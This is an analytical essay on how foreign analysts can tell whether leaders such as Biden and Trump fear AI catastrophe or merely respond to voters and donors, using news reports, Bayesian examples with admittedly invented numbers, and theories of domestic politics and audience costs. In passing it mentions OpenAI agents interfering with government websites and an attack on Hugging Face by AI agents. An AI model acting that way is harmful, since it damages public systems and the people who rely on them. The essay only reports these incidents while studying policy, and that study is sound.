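6. Public speeches. These cost almost nothing, and they mostly show what she wants her audience to think. Their dates are useful, because they show whether she raised the subject before the campaigners did.

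This ranking is rough. A budget of several billion dollars is better evidence than an order that creates a website, and a speech that infuriates the speaker's own voters belongs much higher than sixth. The analyst also has to avoid counting one decision several times, for example when a president agrees at a single meeting to give a speech, sign an order and appoint an adviser.

Even the best evidence may show only that a leader feels strongly, not what she feels strongly about. A president who defies her donors over AI could be worried about human extinction or about her grandchildren's schooling.

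### Biden's executive order of 2023

Joe Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Congress had not sent him a bill, so he could have chosen not to act. He used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents some power over industry, to require companies to tell the government when they were training models using more than 10²⁶ operations and to share their safety test results. The rest of the order covered discrimination, privacy, jobs and visas for AI specialists, so people who had never thought about catastrophe also had reasons to welcome it.

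On the day Biden signed his executive order on AI, the Associated Press published his staff's account of how he came to the subject. Jeff Zients, his chief of staff, recalled him saying that they could not move at a normal government pace. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, said Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog and had learned how little recorded speech a machine needed to clone a voice. Biden and Reed had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and Reed said it gave the president plenty more to worry about.

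Biden seems to have responded to vivid impressions, as Reagan did with Gorbachev. But only the film was about losing control of AI, while the fake images and cloned voices were about deception and fraud. Zients and Reed were also promoting the order at the time and had an interest in describing Biden as alarmed and in charge.

Biden appears to have decided that the government should act quickly, but other people decided what it should ask for. Politico reported in December 2023 that people at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had helped to draft the order's reporting requirements. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic AI risk. The reporting requirements are the part of the order most closely connected with catastrophe, so that part is better evidence of what Biden's advisers and their contacts believed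 than of what he believed.

Biden faced mild pressure to issue the order. ChatGPT had kept AI in the news for almost a year, and a president who did nothing would have looked slow. The leading companies had already promised in July to test their models, so Biden alienated few people in the industry by asking for the results. If a president concerned about a catastrophe would have issued such an order with probability 0.60, and an unconcerned one with probability 0.30, the likelihood ratio is 2. That would raise the estimated probability that Biden was concerned from 0.30 to 0.46.

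His later conduct suggests that any fear he had would not have made him slow down. He kept tightening controls on chip exports to China, and in January 2025 he ordered agencies to offer federal land for AI data centres. In his farewell address that month, with no election ahead of him, he called AI perhaps the most consequential technology of all time and warned of its risks to humanity. He also insisted that America, not China, must lead its development, and President Brandt could have given the same speech.

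### Trump and the state laws

Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the day he returned to office, but this is weak evidence of his views on AI because he revoked dozens of Biden's other orders the same day. He then waited more than 16 months before issuing a fuller AI order of his own, according to CityNews' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026). The table lists his main later acts and shows how well pressure or fear would have predicted each one.

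| What Trump did | Would pressure predict it? | Would fear of a catastrophe predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered federal action against state AI laws (December 2025) | Pressure from investors would; pressure from voters wouldn't | No |
| Wrote that AI's only guardrail should be a smart president (14 September 2026) | Not pressure from voters | No |
| Agreed on an AI channel with China (September) | Weakly, since few voters had asked for one | Somewhat, but so would wanting a successful summit |
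| Signed a voluntary accord with six companies (29 September) | Yes | Weakly; a frightened president would want binding terms |
| Created the Super Intelligence Force (4 October) | Yes | Only if it has real powers |
| Agreed with Xi to keep humans in military decisions (November) | Weakly | Somewhat, but a leader can distrust machines in war without fearing a catastrophe |

Trump's campaign against state AI rules is the strongest evidence of what he believes, because it lost him support on his own side. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, notes that all but one Republican senator had joined every Democrat in opposing a federal ban on state AI regulation. Trump went ahead without them, and his order of 11 December 2025 made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money and set up the task force to sue them.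 In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a theory that would override laws like Colorado's. None of these was a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out, and all of them came from the executive branch, which Trump controls.

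By September 2026, the political downsides of Trump's support for AI were clear. The Irish Times' *Maga base exasperated as Trump embraces AI* (2026) describes Amy Kremer, the founder of Women for Trump, rallying his supporters against a data centre in West Virginia. It also describes his former strategist Steve Bannon joining the socialist senator Bernie Sanders to demand a pause in AI development. In a leaked memo, Trump's own pollster warned candidates that "unqualified support" for more data centres was a losing position. On 31 August, Trump had written that communities should turn data centres away only if they wanted to end up backward and poor, and he didn't back down as opposition grew.

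Fear of these voters can't explain what Trump did, but pressure from his other allies might. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump’s untenable strategy for AI* names the investor David Sacks, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg among those who had persuaded him to resist regulation. Some conservatives blame Sacks in particular. If they are right, Trump gave in to these allies while resisting pressure from voters, much as Dahl gave in to her donors when she vetoed the bill. He may also have chosen these advisers because he already agreed with them, just as investors may have funded Newsom because of views he already held.

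The few reports of what Trump says in private suggest that he is enthusiastic about AI. According to Time magazine's sources, Elon Musk brought the chatbot Grok to a meeting in the Oval Office in December 2025, and Trump questioned it for hours. He asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States seized their president. Grok predicted that they would celebrate, and people did celebrate after the seizure in January. Trump reportedly left the meeting calling Grok a genius. Some days after his post of 31 August, aides showed him polls in which Americans worried about jobs, costs and losing control of AI, and he was unmoved. This account comes from 24tv.ua's *Трамп радився з нейромережею Grok перед арештом Мадуро та назвав її геніальною*, which summarises Time's report.

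These sources are anonymous, and an aide who wanted stricter rules might well describe the president as someone who won't listen. But the story about the polls matches his public behaviour. When someone asked him about OpenAI agents interfering with government websites, he wanted to know who had hacked the sites and said they weren't allowed to. One offhand answer is weak evidence, but he may think of AI as a tool that some person must be directing, in which case warnings about systems acting on their own would make little sense to him.

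### The remark about guardrails

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed with him. Two days later Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". This was his third rejection of calls for safety rules in three days, according to Scribner's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026). MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’* reports that he also dismissed warnings about AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" as a hoax.

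Taken literally, the remark is about who should control AI companies, not whether they are dangerous. In the same posts, Trump claimed credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things and said the government already had tremendous power over such companies. A president could believe the danger is real and still want to handle it himself, without a statute that also limited him, though the word "hoax" counts against that reading.

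A social media post is normally the weakest kind of evidence. This one deserves a little more weight because its author had an election in seven weeks and, according to The Irish Times, polls showed that almost two thirds of Americans shared the fears he was mocking. But share prices were slipping that morning at the prospect of a slower AI build-out, so he had a reason to reassure investors whatever he believed.

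Trump's closest advisers did not all agree with him. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had long worried about AI's risks, and Bessent feared that errant models could severely damage the financial system. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reported that senior officials had been meeting almost daily to plan possible guardrails. If a strict federal rule appears, an analyst should check whether these officials wrote it while the president's attention was elsewhere. Their views also matter because they might be in the room when he decides how to respond to a rival's offer.

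### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, five weeks before the midterm elections, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

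Such an accord is just what we would expect from electoral pressure. Trump's party was losing votes over AI, and he could now say he had acted without having to restrict an industry he admired. The companies also had little to lose. A president frightened of AI would presumably have wanted terms that a company couldn't abandon when its competitors pulled ahead.

Trump did take on one risk. In *Trump, Big AI go all-in together*, Basu (2026) argues that neither he nor the companies can plausibly deny responsibility if things go wrong. In Quek's terms, he tied his hands a little, because a disaster at one of these companies would now embarrass him more. But a president who thinks disaster is a hoax wouldn't expect that embarrassment and could sign as readily as a worried one, so we can't tell from Trump's signature which he is.

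Trump may also have been persuaded. *A 'Morally Binding' White House Accord on AI Safety*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts that he had a private dinner with Amodei between the September summit with China and the accord. Trump had announced that he would argue for winning at the dinner. Afterwards he called Amodei "fantastic" and said that everyone agreed. He might have learned something that evening that changed his mind, but officials don't draft an accord among six companies in a few days, and the polls and the incidents with AI agents were also pushing him toward an accord.

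The Super Intelligence Force followed on 4 October. Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge, and *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Bessent also joined. Choosing powerful people with other work to do suggests that Trump considered the subject important, but it doesn't show which part of it concerned him. The force will consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Consulting such a wide range of groups makes more sense for a government worried about its voters than for one worried about runaway models, which would mainly need engineers and the power to stop a release.

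Staffing would be a better test of a leader's concern than titles. The United States already had an AI Safety Institute, founded under Biden to evaluate advanced models. The Trump administration has renamed it twice, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that Congress will ask how changes in its leadership and staff have affected its capacity. An analyst should raise her estimate of Trump's concern if she finds that Clayton's force has hired a hundred people to test models, but not if it has mostly held meetings with churches.

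### The talks with China

In September Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Shortly before Xi arrived, Trump had stopped efforts to draft a global agreement restricting AI development, saying his government rejected any "globalist scheme of control". He was willing to discuss AI risks as long as he wasn't asked to slow development.

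At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The details come from Bessent, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Few American voters were asking for this, so electoral pressure is a poor explanation. But leaders could agree to it without fearing AI much. Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Commanders dislike giving up control of their weapons, and neither state has to train a smaller model or show the other its software.

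Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries, and that American companies must keep their lead. An analyst in Beijing would be right to conclude that the agreement is evidence about who gives orders in a war but offers almost no evidence of restraint in that competition.

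### What Trump has done since the election

The weeks after the 3 November midterms offer a partial natural test of what Trump believes. If he had softened only to help his party, he could now drop the accord and go back to opposing every restriction. If he had become worried, we would expect him to have gone further.

Trump has done a little of each. On 6 November, three days after his party's heavy losses, he declared himself "100% in favor of Super Intelligence" and wrote that only foolish leaders would refuse its riches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth*. The day before, the Justice Department had announced a task force on AI. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that it is supposed to stop criminals and foreign states from exploiting the technology, not to restrain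 the companies that build it. At a summit in Shenzhen two weeks later, Trump again rejected "globalist regulation" but described AI as "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to News' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). His tone had softened since September, when he called fears about AI a hoax, but a president can easily admit that anything has "some bad elements".

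Work on the accord has also continued since the campaign ended, which is some evidence that it was more than an election stunt. On 3 December, officials and the six companies set dates for carrying it out, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and its board is to "aim" to review compliance by 31 January 2027.

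However, the pressure had moved from the voters to the new Congress. Democrats take control in January with plans for independent safety assessments and clearer liability for AI companies, and a president who wants to veto those bills will find it easier if he can point to auditors already at work. The deadlines suit that purpose. A decision to make the accord compulsory would be a clearer sign of belief, especially if Trump made it over the companies' objections. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering that step when he signed the accord.

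Foreign observers already distinguish Trump's own position from the domestic politics around him. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times, in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), that the Republicans' losses had not changed the president's basic approach to China. His reasoning is an example of the consistency test, since domestic politics had changed and Trump's policy hadn't.

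The evidence as a whole fits a president who sees AI mainly as a source of wealth and national power, accepts that criminals and enemies can misuse it, and gives little thought to the chance of a catastrophe. The strongest support for this reading is his resistance to state laws and his consistency before and after the election. The accord and the talks don't contradict it, because a president who wasn't worried about catastrophe could agree to both without giving up much.

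### Asking officials directly

An anonymous survey avoids some of these difficulties, because officials can't win votes with answers that nobody can trace to them. But researchers have mostly surveyed people far below the top of government. Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local US policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT (*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, 2025). The officials expected harms such as surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, and many felt they knew too little to make decisions about AI. Republican support for regulation rose to a majority between the two surveys, which shows how quickly such opinions can change when a subject enters the news.

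Interviews with national legislators come mainly from campaigners. ControlAI, a group that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025 and reported that very few were up to date on AI or its risks. These legislators had agreed to meet campaigners who wanted to persuade them, so their reactions can't be taken to represent Parliament as a whole. The finding that few were up to date is more believable, because legislators who didn't accept a briefing were probably no better informed.

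Low response rates can distort even a neutral survey. Suppose 20 per cent of a legislature fears a catastrophe, and 21 per cent of the fearful members answer a questionnaire about AI risk but only 7 per cent of the others do. The overall response rate is then about 10 per cent, and 43 per cent of the answers come from fearful members. A newspaper would report that nearly half of legislators fear a catastrophe, when the true share is a fifth. The survey could also understate the share if worried members kept quiet for fear of a leak. The handful of people who would decide how a state behaves in a race don't fill in questionnaires, and a survey of several hundred legislators is very weak evidence of what they believe.

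### Warnings that look like manipulation

A leader's statements to a rival about AI risk are especially hard to use as evidence, because anyone who wants a competitor to slow down has a reason to exaggerate the danger. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) analyzes this problem formally, though for two competing AI laboratories rather than states. Each laboratory has a private system for detecting danger and must decide whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

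In the model, laboratories that fear losing their place in the race set too high a risk threshold for acting, so even a compelling warning fails to produce joint action. A laboratory that discloses evidence selectively to make a warning look more severe can also destroy trust in the evidence both sides share. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it independently.

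A warning is more convincing when a rival government can verify it. Suppose the rival puts the chance of a serious danger at 0.20, and a state that had found the danger would warn others with probability 0.80. If a state that had found nothing would also warn with probability 0.60, to slow its rival down, a warning raises the rival's estimate only to 0.25. If the rival could check the evidence, a false alarm would probably fail and embarrass the state that raised it, so the probability of a false alarm might fall from 0.60 to 0.10. The same warning would then raise the estimate to 0.67.

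Unlike laboratories, states have intelligence services that can sometimes verify a claim without permission. But states also have a longer history of deceiving one another, and presidents can't judge technical warnings themselves, so they have to rely on advisers and companies with interests of their own.

In September, American leaders directed this suspicion mainly at American companies. Trump said that only China was happy about the "conspiracy" against AI. Vance compared the companies' requests for regulation to "a Trojan horse". Sacks told Amodei and Altman to go ahead and slow down if their models frightened them, but to stop pretending that their motives were "purely altruistic" when they faced huge liability for a damaging cyberattack. His posts appear in WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). At about the same time, Beijing dismissed American warnings as fearmongering.

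A leader who rejects a warning may therefore doubt the messenger rather than the danger. Sacks admitted that he hadn't seen what the laboratories had seen, so his reply doesn't show that he had weighed the evidence of catastrophic risk and found it weak. A rival would also learn little about a leader's fears from a warning that served that leader's interests. In November Bessent described Chinese models as "dangerous" and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Chinese officials are unlikely to take that as proof that he is deeply worried about AI. American officials would be much easier to believe if they used the new channel to hand over records of the Hugging Face attack, in enough detail for Chinese engineers to reproduce the agents' behaviour.

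### What refusing a popular rule reveals

Trump refused rules that most voters wanted. Earlier, a refusal under such pressure lowered the estimated probability that a president was concerned from 0.30 to 0.13. But "concerned" there meant fearing a catastrophe enough to want the licensing law. Some presidents might fear a catastrophe but still refuse the law because they fear losing the race more. Brandt, by contrast, thought licensing would help her win.

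Suppose the analyst gives these frightened racers the same starting probability as frightened presidents who want the rule, and keeps the total at 30 per cent. These numbers are also invented.

| Kind of president | Before | Chance of refusing the rule | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears a catastrophe and wants the rule | 15% | 0.10 | 4.5% |
| Fears a catastrophe, but fears losing the race more | 15% | 0.70 | 31.8% |
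| Doesn't fear a catastrophe | 70% | 0.30 | 63.6% |

The refusal nearly rules out the first kind of president. Yet the chance that she fears a catastrophe rises only from 30 to about 36 per cent, because an unafraid president would usually have given the voters what they wanted. This assumes that unafraid presidents care little about the race. If they also wanted to win it, for the money or the military power, and refused with probability 0.60, the chance that she fears a catastrophe would fall to 22 per cent.

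Trump's repeated claim that "whoever wins AI, wins" could come from a leader who fears AI but races anyway, or from one who doesn't fear it. The analyst can try to tell them apart by looking at their stance on precautions that would hardly slow the race, such as reporting serious incidents or protecting models from theft. A leader who fears AI should want these precautions at home, since an accident there could kill her as surely as one abroad. If she opposes even these, the race is a poor explanation for her opposition, and she probably isn't afraid.

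Trump's record on precautions that demand little of companies is mixed. He has tried to override state AI laws in general, including some that require little more than disclosure, but he says he objects to fifty sets of rules and would prefer a single national one. A president who had that objection but feared AI would presumably have asked Congress for strict national rules on incidents and security. The White House instead asked for a "minimally burdensome" standard.

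## What the source of a rule implies for behaviour in a race

Suppose the analyst has traced the origins of a licensing law and can tell her minister with some confidence whether the president wanted it or gave in to people who did. On the constraint reading, this shouldn't matter to the minister, because the law forbids the same training runs either way.

In a race, someone will still have to decide on enforcement, exemptions and any offer of a mutual slowdown after an AI law passes. The analyst therefore has to forecast who will be in charge by then and what people at home will be demanding.

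### A forecast for two laws

She could start with two probabilities. One is the chance that whoever leads the state when the race becomes serious will be concerned about a catastrophe, in the earlier sense. The other is the chance that there will be strong domestic pressure for restraint at that time. The table gives the probability of restraint for each combination. (These numbers are invented too.)

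| | Pressure for restraint | No pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned leader | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Unconcerned leader | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Concern adds 0.4 whether or not there is pressure, and pressure adds 0.3 whether or not the leader is concerned. If *c* is the chance of concern and *p* the chance of pressure, the forecast is

$$P(\text{restraint}) = 0.1 + 0.4c + 0.3p$$

By the earlier estimates, a president who enacted a law without pressure had a 0.84 chance of being concerned, and one who enacted a law under pressure had a 0.36 chance. If there is an even chance that she will have left office by the time the race becomes serious, and her unknown successor has a 0.30 chance of being concerned, then *c* is 0.57 for the law without pressure (halfway between 0.84 and 0.30) and 0.33 for the law under pressure. If, in addition, future pressure has a probability of 0.2 where there was none before and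 0.8 where it has already produced a law, the forecasts are 0.39 for the law without pressure and 0.47 for the law under pressure.

So the law that reveals less about the president is the better sign of restraint, but only slightly. An analyst who didn't know where the law came from wouldn't be far wrong. She would put the chance of pressure behind it at 78 per cent, as before, and forecast restraint at 0.45.

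The minister's doubts look reasonable so far. But the forecasts behave very differently when the assumptions change.

| Assumption changed | Law passed without pressure | Law passed under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| The same president is certain to stay | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| A new leader is certain | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Future pressure has probability 0.2 in both cases | 0.39 | 0.29 |
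| The work is secret, so pressure adds nothing | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Half of concerned leaders would rather race | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Pressure is mostly about other harms and adds only 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

If the president leaves, the forecast for her own law falls from 0.50 to 0.28, while the forecast for the law she signed under pressure hardly moves. If the campaign behind that second law collapses, its forecast falls by 18 points and the forecast for her own law doesn't change. Analysts therefore need to know the source of a law to know which news to watch for.

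### Work that voters can't see

Voters can't demand limits on a military project they have never heard of, but a president who fears AI can learn about it and limit it too. This is the best reason to prefer evidence of what leaders believe to evidence of the pressure on them.

Patell and Guest describe how little Congress may learn about such projects. They write about restraint in *using* AI against other states, but their account of American secrecy also matters for restraint in building AI. The Defense Department protects its most sensitive technology in Special Access Programs. The secretary of defence can waive some of the usual reporting on a programme, in which case only the chair, the senior opposition member and two staff of each relevant committee receive the information.

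The rules on covert action leave similar gaps. The president normally has to notify the intelligence committees before an operation begins, but in extraordinary circumstances may notify only eight senior members of Congress. The law also lets the president report late, as long as the report arrives "in a timely fashion", and Congress and the White House have disagreed about what that means. Patell and Guest think these exceptions could leave Congress uninformed indefinitely.

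President Costa could therefore enforce his licensing law against every company in the country while a classified laboratory trained a larger model than any of theirs. He would have no objection of his own, and his voters wouldn't know about it, whereas President Adler would at least want to stop it.

A president may fear careless companies but trust her own generals. If so, her licensing law doesn't show what she allows the generals to do. An analyst would learn more from a case where she limited a military project with nothing to gain from it publicly. Such cases are rare, and foreigners seldom hear about them.

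### Leaders leave, and some frightened leaders race

An AI rule that rests on a president's own fear of AI may not outlast her time in office. Biden issued his AI rules by executive order, so Trump could revoke them without Congress. Abiri (2025) recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the new administration dismissed the order's requirements as "onerous" and directed officials to plan for American dominance in AI. Trump has had far more trouble with state laws, which he has been trying to override since 2025.

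The rules that give the best evidence of what leaders believe therefore tend to be the easiest to undo. An order that nobody asked for is evidence of a president's beliefs because she acted alone, but her successor can revoke it alone too.

How much this matters depends on the country. Xi Jinping faces no term limit or competitive election. If the chance of a new leader is only one in ten, the forecast for the law passed without pressure rises from 0.39 to 0.47, almost the same as the other law's 0.48. But an analyst could hardly ever start from 0.84 for Xi, because she would need a burdensome rule that he had examined himself.

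A successor's views also depend on how that person comes to office. A president who picks her own successor may choose someone who shares her fears, while a backlash against her law could bring in someone who campaigned against it. The figure of 0.30 is only a placeholder until the candidates are known.

Fear can also push a leader towards racing, as it does President Brandt. Abiri cites 2023 testimony to Congress in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned of grave threats to national security within two or three years, but argued that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries who didn't share American values. By September 2026 he was calling for the industry to slow down. He doesn't decide what the United States does, but his example suggests that much the same fear can support racing or slowing down, depending on circumstances and on what a person believes about the rival.

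If half of concerned leaders reason like Brandt and are no more likely to hold back than unconcerned leaders, the forecasts fall to 0.27 and 0.41. The forecast drops more for the law that came from belief, because almost all the evidence it gave the analyst was about the president's fear.

### The table at home

Domestic pressure, unlike belief, can supposedly hold a leader to her word. The classic account is Putnam (1988), *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, which compares negotiation to a game at two tables. Foreign leaders sit across one table from her. Legislators, party figures, agencies and interest groups sit around the other, and they can remove her if they dislike the outcome.

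Any deal a leader makes abroad needs *ratification* at home. Putnam uses the word to mean whatever the country must do to endorse a deal or carry it out, with or without a vote. A country's *win-set* is the set of all deals that would be ratified, and two countries can agree only if their win-sets overlap.

Suppose a rival will accept a mutual pause in training only if it lasts at least nine months. President Adler sincerely wants a pause and would sign for a year, but his legislature will pay for at most six months of inspections, so he can't meet the rival's minimum. President Costa privately thinks a pause is silly, but his legislature, which contains the coalition that passed his licensing law, would support one of up to a year. He can therefore offer nine months and deliver them.

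Adler might sign for nine months anyway and then fail to get the money. Putnam calls this *involuntary defection*, as opposed to cheating by choice. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a customs practice, but Congress didn't ratify the change. Japan's prime minister Sato made President Nixon a promise about textiles that he couldn't keep. In the mid-1980s the Germans hesitated to coordinate economic policy with Washington because they doubted that Reagan could cut the budget deficit, however much he wanted to.

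Governments can keep promises even when a simple model of self-interest would predict cheating. At the Bonn summit of 1978, Germany and Japan made economic concessions in return for President Carter's promise to lift controls on oil prices, and they carried out their parts of the bargain more than six months before he acted on his. He could have accepted their concessions and done nothing in return, but hardly anyone in his administration, on either side of the argument about oil, treated the promise as irrelevant. Putnam attributes this to the political and diplomatic damage that breaking it would have caused.

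Putnam's argument gives an analyst reason to care about coalitions, but not quite enough to ignore the president's beliefs. For simplicity, he begins with a negotiator who has no policy preferences and wants only a deal that people at home will accept, so his basic model leaves out belief. A leader who does have preferences decides whether to seek a deal at all. Costa's legislature would support a nine-month pause, but if nobody demands one, he may never propose it.

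The domestic groups whose approval a deal needs can also be the ones who want to race. Ratification needn't be democratic, and Putnam mentions that Japan's military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty of 1930. In an AI slowdown, the companies that own the data centres and the agencies that want the models would have ways to obstruct a deal, whatever voters thought.

A leader who wants to break a promise can blame her legislature, and Putnam admits that outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the legislature really forced her to. If Costa resumes training after seven months and says that Congress cut off the inspectors' money, the rival needs to know whether Costa asked Congress to do it.

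### Legislatures that take part

Lisa Martin's *Democratic Commitments* (2000) concerns the organised participation of legislatures in international agreements, which is more lasting than a coalition that may win a single vote and then lose interest. According to Alm and Burkhart's review, the book's main claim is that such participation makes a democracy's promises more credible and leads to more cooperation. Martin argues that legislatures have influence mainly after an agreement is signed, when somebody has to pass laws and provide money.

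She studied American food aid, among other cases, and found that attempts to use it in ways that needed long-term commitments had failed without support from Congress. In Europe, she found that countries whose parliaments took part early, such as Denmark, had a better record of carrying out what they had agreed in Brussels.

For a foreign analyst, this suggests looking beyond the vote on an AI law to what the legislature does next. If a committee holds regular hearings on licences and has the power to see the inspectors' reports, a president will find it harder to let the law lapse quietly.

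Martin also expects legislatures to formalise their role when their interests conflict with the executive's. If Congress gives itself a role in enforcing an AI law, it may be doing so because it distrusts the president. The analyst should then slightly lower her estimate of how likely the president is to be concerned, and raise her estimate of how likely the restraint is to last, so she needs to keep the two estimates separate.

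Martin studied established democracies, so we can't infer much about China from her findings, and Alm and Burkhart note that she relied on data other researchers had collected. Her cases (sanctions, food aid and European law) also differ from a race in which one side may fear for its survival. Parliaments might join early in the agreements they already like, in which case their support would explain the better record, not their participation. And a democracy can comply fully with an agreement that requires very little while still racing.

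### Would voters punish a broken promise?

*Audience costs* are the political damage leaders suffer at home for going back on their word in foreign affairs. Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) treats a crisis as a contest in which each leader keeps deciding whether to attack, escalate or back down. A leader who backs down suffers audience costs, which grow as the public confrontation continues. Each side can therefore learn how much the other cares from its persistence.

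This theory is about threats, while a promise to slow AI development is a promise to hold back. Voters might feel quite differently about a leader breaking that kind of promise. A president who threatens war and then retreats may look weak, but one who promises to pause AI training and then resumes it may look as if she is protecting the country.

In *Backing Out Or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) studied promises to stay out of a conflict. They begin with two presidents who broke such promises: Abraham Lincoln, who pledged in his first inaugural address not to invade the South, and Woodrow Wilson, who campaigned in 1916 on having kept the country out of war. In their experiment, Americans disapproved more of a president who entered a conflict after promising to stay out than of one who behaved consistently.

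That result is encouraging for anyone who hopes voters will enforce a slowdown, but it may not be reliable. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), a preprint, repeated the experiment in July and August 2021. Respondents again punished a president who backed out of a military commitment, but not one who entered a conflict after promising to stay out. People's views about intervention may have changed between the two experiments, or the first result could have been partly luck.

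For audience costs to work as a signal, the other side must also notice them. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* tested this on 1,404 Americans and found that people in the threatened country correctly saw that a foreign leader would face political damage at home for backing down. But that experiment was again about threats, and the respondents weren't officials deciding whether to trust a treaty.

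Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to gain by it. The same doubt applies to a pause in training. If voters wanted the pause because they feared AI, they may well punish a president for ending it, but they would be objecting to the end of the pause rather than to the broken promise. The rival is then relying on those voters to stay afraid, and a public pledge from the president gives it little further assurance.

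### When AI changes the stakes

Even if domestic pressure restrains a leader now, it may not restrain her later. Patell and Guest call one version of this the *power shift problem*. A state's behaviour today may be a poor guide to how it would behave if AI gave it far more power than any other state. A penalty that looks enormous now could seem trivial to a country whose economy had grown many times over, and a state that dominated the others might no longer care whether they trusted it.

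Their *type shift problem* is that a state's aims can change. Standard signalling models treat those aims as fixed, but new leaders take office and sitting leaders change their minds. A rival may also suspect that power corrupts, so that a president who doesn't want to dominate anyone today will want to once she can.

Both problems concern the use of AI against other states, and they apply only partly to a decision to slow down. As a state nears a large lead, the reward for breaking a slowdown grows but the voters' displeasure doesn't, so pressure loses some of its force. The same is true for a leader like Brandt. But a leader like Adler fears what his own country's systems might do, so he should become more willing to stop as they become more powerful.

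This is perhaps the best argument for caring about belief. If the decisive choice comes when a state is about to take the lead, the 0.3 that pressure adds may shrink to very little, and the outcome will depend on whether a concerned leader is in office and, if so, which kind. The analyst can't observe how a president would behave in that position, because no president has yet been in it. Patell and Guest suggest that continued diplomacy can at least supply fresh evidence about whether a state's aims are changing, so the analyst's estimate needs a date.

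### What happens when the rival pulls ahead

So far the pressure has all been for restraint, but in a race much of it may be against restraint. Abiri uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should give up safety oversight to win, because every extra month of speed is worth more to its security than any reduction in risk. Politicians who hold this belief plan to win first and deal with the dangers afterwards.

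Abiri collects many examples from the United States. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In 2025 OpenAI told the government that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. That May the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the moratorium never became law.

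Abiri finds a narrower version of the same pattern in China. The 2023 draft rules on generative AI would have required companies to get a licence before releasing a product. The final rules dropped that requirement, along with an unrealistic demand for accuracy, but kept the security assessments and the political controls on content. Chinese leaders were apparently willing to give up rules that slowed companies down, but not those that protected the party.

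These examples show that people use the race as an argument against rules, but it is less clear how often the argument changes the result. Companies that dislike a rule have commercial reasons to oppose it, and may cite China only because that is the most respectable argument available. Abiri thinks the idea survives because it suits companies and politicians. The argument has also failed several times. California and New York passed their laws after the moratorium was defeated, and one Republican lobbyist conceded that the message about China hadn't persuaded voters in 2026.

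But American voters heard that message while American companies were generally ahead, so a law's supporters could think the country had room to be careful. They might change their minds if a Chinese company released a much better model, which is when the law would matter most.

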